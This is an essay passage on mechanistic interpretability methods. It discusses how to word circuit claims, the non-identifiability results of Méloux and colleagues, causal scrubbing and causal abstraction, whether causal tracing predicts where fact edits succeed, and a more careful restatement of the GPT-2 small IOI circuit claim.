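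This account revises Craver's earlier version, mutual manipulability, which required that changing the part changes the whole and vice versa. Critics objected that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts, so the revised version calls for intervening on the input that starts the process. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revision keeps the spirit of the original without its confusion. Even if they are right, the three experiments show that a component lies on a causal path from prompt to answer, which may be all that a researcher studying a transformer needs.

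### Attaching the method to the claim

These accounts help when a component matters under one contrast and not another, but researchers still have to decide what to say when whole circuits differ. Miller and colleagues make the best case for stating every claim relative to its method. They hold that the ablation partly defines the task, and they point out that a different method might have produced an IOI circuit with different edges, and so a different algorithm.

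*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. Under this definition, the result varies with the graph, the rule for selecting edges and the measure of faithfulness.

Tying claims to a method is a good rule for reporting results, but it stops short of explaining the model's mechanism. Researchers who replace 118 of GPT-2 small's heads with averages hope to learn about the intact model. Claims tied to a method are also hard to refute, since anyone who gets a different result with another method has by definition tested something else. The rule by itself also doesn't distinguish a well-chosen ablation from one that breaks the model.

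### Looking for what stays the same

A follower of Woodward would look for results that hold when the method or prompts change. If a head matters under several corruptions, metrics and ablations, its importance is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

It is hard to decide what must stay the same across patching results for them to show the same mechanism. Lists of edges are a poor criterion because they change with the search settings and the sample of prompts, while function can be much more stable. In the word-frequency experiments, circuits with different edges worked on each other's prompts, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* infers that the search algorithms sample from a class of equivalent subgraphs. A mechanism would then be what these subgraphs have in common under intervention.

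A mechanism also shouldn't have to look the same under every method. In one of the compiled Tracr models, an edge that carries only token positions is necessary under zero ablation but unnecessary under resampling. Keeping only the edges that both methods select would remove a connection the program uses. An explanation of the model predicts this disagreement, so the disagreement supports that explanation. It is therefore most useful to require that the same explanation hold across methods, correctly predicting where results will change and where they won't.

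### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A more pessimistic view is that several incompatible mechanisms may fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained networks small enough that they could check a very large number of candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

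They first searched for circuits by removing every neuron and connection outside each candidate and checking whether what was left still gave the right answer on all the validation data. Eighty-five circuits passed. For each one, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 interpretations in all.

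A made-up neuron that adds inputs a and b shows how one activation can support two labels:

| a | b | Neuron's activation | Label if 1 counts as "on" | Label if 1 counts as "off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | On | Off |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | On | On |

The neuron computes "a or b" with one cut-off and "a and b" with the other. Later neurons may or may not rule out one of these readings. For example, if one other neuron detects "both inputs are 1" and another detects "both inputs are 0", those two are enough to determine XOR, so the output is consistent with either reading of the adding neuron.

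Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Within the limits they set, 56 formulas compute XOR. They tested only two of these on this network and found 159 ways to match the formulas' intermediate steps to neurons so that every patch changed the output exactly as the formula predicted, with at least one such match for each formula.

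As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and its neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

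Some of these counts exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers, even if its output values differed from the network's. The definition also allows one passing circuit to contain another, so many of the 85 may be close variants. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so a researcher has few ways to tell algorithms apart.

There is less evidence from larger networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers have only three neurons each, and the rest of the network was too large to search. They acknowledge that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

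They consider two replies. One is that explanations don't have to be unique if they predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply works only if the rival explanations make the same predictions on the inputs that matter. If their predictions match on the tested inputs but differ on others, even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to find out which explanation is right.

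The other reply is to require more of an explanation before accepting it. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still leaves more than one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in stricter causal requirements and in testing an explanation against several criteria at once.

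Repeated searches in language models have found that different sets of edges can perform the same task. This is weaker than the result for XOR, where incompatible algorithms passed the same tests. We don't yet know how often that happens in a model trained on text.

### Defining tasks by what the model treats alike

Circuits can also disagree because the researcher grouped the prompts badly. "Indirect object identification" is a category from grammar, and a model trained to predict text need not divide its computations the same way. Franco and colleagues respond by explaining families of similar prompts instead of tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* rejects this approach because it would leave new templates unexplained. It regards the dependence of circuits on templates as a shortcoming both of current models and of how researchers define tasks.

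The best argument for taking the groups from the model is that they can reveal something new. In the prompts that Franco and colleagues traced, GPT-2 small's circuits for IOI varied with the order of the names but hardly at all with the wording, which nobody would have known from the grammar of the sentences.

To avoid making "one circuit per task" true by definition, researchers can group some prompts and then predict which group new prompts will belong to. They also need a better criterion for grouping prompts than shared edges. A more direct test is to swap activations between two prompts and check whether the behaviour persists.

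### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Researchers at Redwood Research built a method on such exchanges in 2022. Causal scrubbing, which Heimersheim and Nanda cite as a well-known way to confirm a proposed circuit, tests what each part of the circuit computes. If a component matters only because it computes some quantity, its activation from any other prompt with the same value of that quantity should work equally well. The procedure has four steps:

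1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of quantities and matches each one to a part of the model.
2. Working backwards from the output, the researcher recomputes each part using other prompts on which its quantity has the same value. The inputs to that part come from further prompts, chosen separately to agree on the inputs' own quantities.
3. Any part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant gets its activation from a random prompt.
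4. The researcher averages the model's performance over many such exchanges and compares it with the intact model's.

This is a stricter requirement than faithfulness. An ordinary faithfulness test does not intervene on the activations inside the circuit, so a circuit can pass even if the researcher has completely misunderstood what its heads do.

If the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same positions should not reduce the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by 31%, so the hypothesis must also include the name's identity. This tests only one stage of the circuit, while a full causal scrub would replace activations at every stage at once.

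A hypothesis can also pass because it rules out very little. If the hypothesis is that a head depends on every word of the prompt, the prompt can only be replaced with itself, so performance can't drop. A good score is stronger evidence when the hypothesis permits more replacements. A full scrub also takes a lot of computation because it treats each path through the model separately, which Miller and colleagues say is often impractical.

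Causal scrubbing tests whether exchanges that shouldn't matter have no effect. Causal abstraction also tests what happens when a quantity changes. The researcher writes down an algorithm, sets one of its variables to the value it has on a second prompt, and works out the algorithm's answer. The researcher then patches the matching part of the network with its activation from that second prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

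Suppose an algorithm for IOI has a variable for the position of the repeated name. Its value is "first" in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and "second" if the first two names are swapped. Setting it to "second" in the original sentence makes the algorithm treat "Mary" as the repeated name and answer "John". The corresponding patch to the S-inhibition heads made GPT-2 small's average logit difference negative, which is consistent with the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy would measure on how many prompts the answer changed, which the average doesn't show.

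Even a perfect score on interchange tests doesn't establish causal abstraction in the full sense. Méloux and colleagues note that the theory requires the algorithm to account for all the network's states, and requires a causal reason for anything the explanation leaves out. Interchange tests check only the parts that the researcher has matched to a variable.

The results of both methods also depend on the inputs. Suppose a network outputs x + max(0, x − 100), and a researcher claims that it copies x. If every test input is below 100, the second term is always zero, so swapping activations between those inputs never contradicts the claim. But at x = 150, the network outputs 200 instead of 150. More tests below 100 would make the researcher more confident, but the claim would still be wrong at 150.

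Language models could contain many such terms. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the IOI circuit respond to romantic objects, and a dataset without those objects would not reveal these components. If a circuit passes a test on one distribution, that supports a claim about another only if we have some reason to think no new components become active there, and a transfer test provides part of that reason.

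### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If patching located the mechanism for recalling a fact, one might expect it to show where to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing this way to choose which MLP layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption one fact at a time.

They used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject, restored five adjacent MLP layers, and measured how much of the answer's lost probability came back. They then used Meng and colleagues' editing method at each of nine layers to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

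In GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit at layer 6, the layer usually edited, where the correlation between tracing effect and editing score was −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures are less striking because average edit scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so at most layers there was little variation for tracing to explain. This objection applies less to Hase and colleagues' other experiments, which covered four editing methods and several further goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most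 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing results were most clearly linked to editing success when the editing task resembled tracing. In that task, the model was fine-tuned to give the right answer despite the noise on the subject. Even then, tracing results improved the prediction of editing success by only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where activations carry information about the answer, as causal tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights can alter that answer. They don't dismiss tracing, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject, and edits aimed at that token work better on average than edits aimed at other tokens. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit to one layer may override what several others contribute.

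The result limits what tracing and editing can show about each other. A large tracing effect supports the claim that restoring those activations helps to bring back the answer after noise, but it doesn't show that the weights there are the best ones to change. A successful edit doesn't confirm the location either, since edits also succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect. Like stimulating a neuron in the worm, an edit shows that the experimenter can produce the behaviour from that point, but not that the behaviour normally starts there.

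The experiments cover short English statements of fact and two models of up to 6 billion parameters. Localisation might be a better guide to editing in other settings, but researchers would have to show this by comparing edits at several locations, because editing only the location identified by patching can't show whether other locations would have worked just as well.

### An overbroad claim, rewritten

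A short summary of the IOI work might read:

> GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which finds the repeated name and outputs the other one.

The evidence supports something closer to this:

On sentences from 15 templates that contain two names, one of them repeated, GPT-2 small on average prefers the name that occurs once. A circuit of 26 attention heads preserves 87% of that average preference when researchers keep each head only at the positions where the circuit uses it, replace all other head outputs with averages over a few sentences with three unrelated names, and leave the MLP layers in place. Patching four of the 26 heads can reverse the preference, mainly by changing a signal about the position of the repeated name.

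The longer version omits any claim that the model needs a particular head to copy the name, because the backup name movers take over when the main ones fail. It also uses "the name that occurs once" instead of "the indirect object", because the two are the same in every template. To justify the grammatical term, researchers would need to show that the same heads still select the indirect object in sentences where both names occur equally often.
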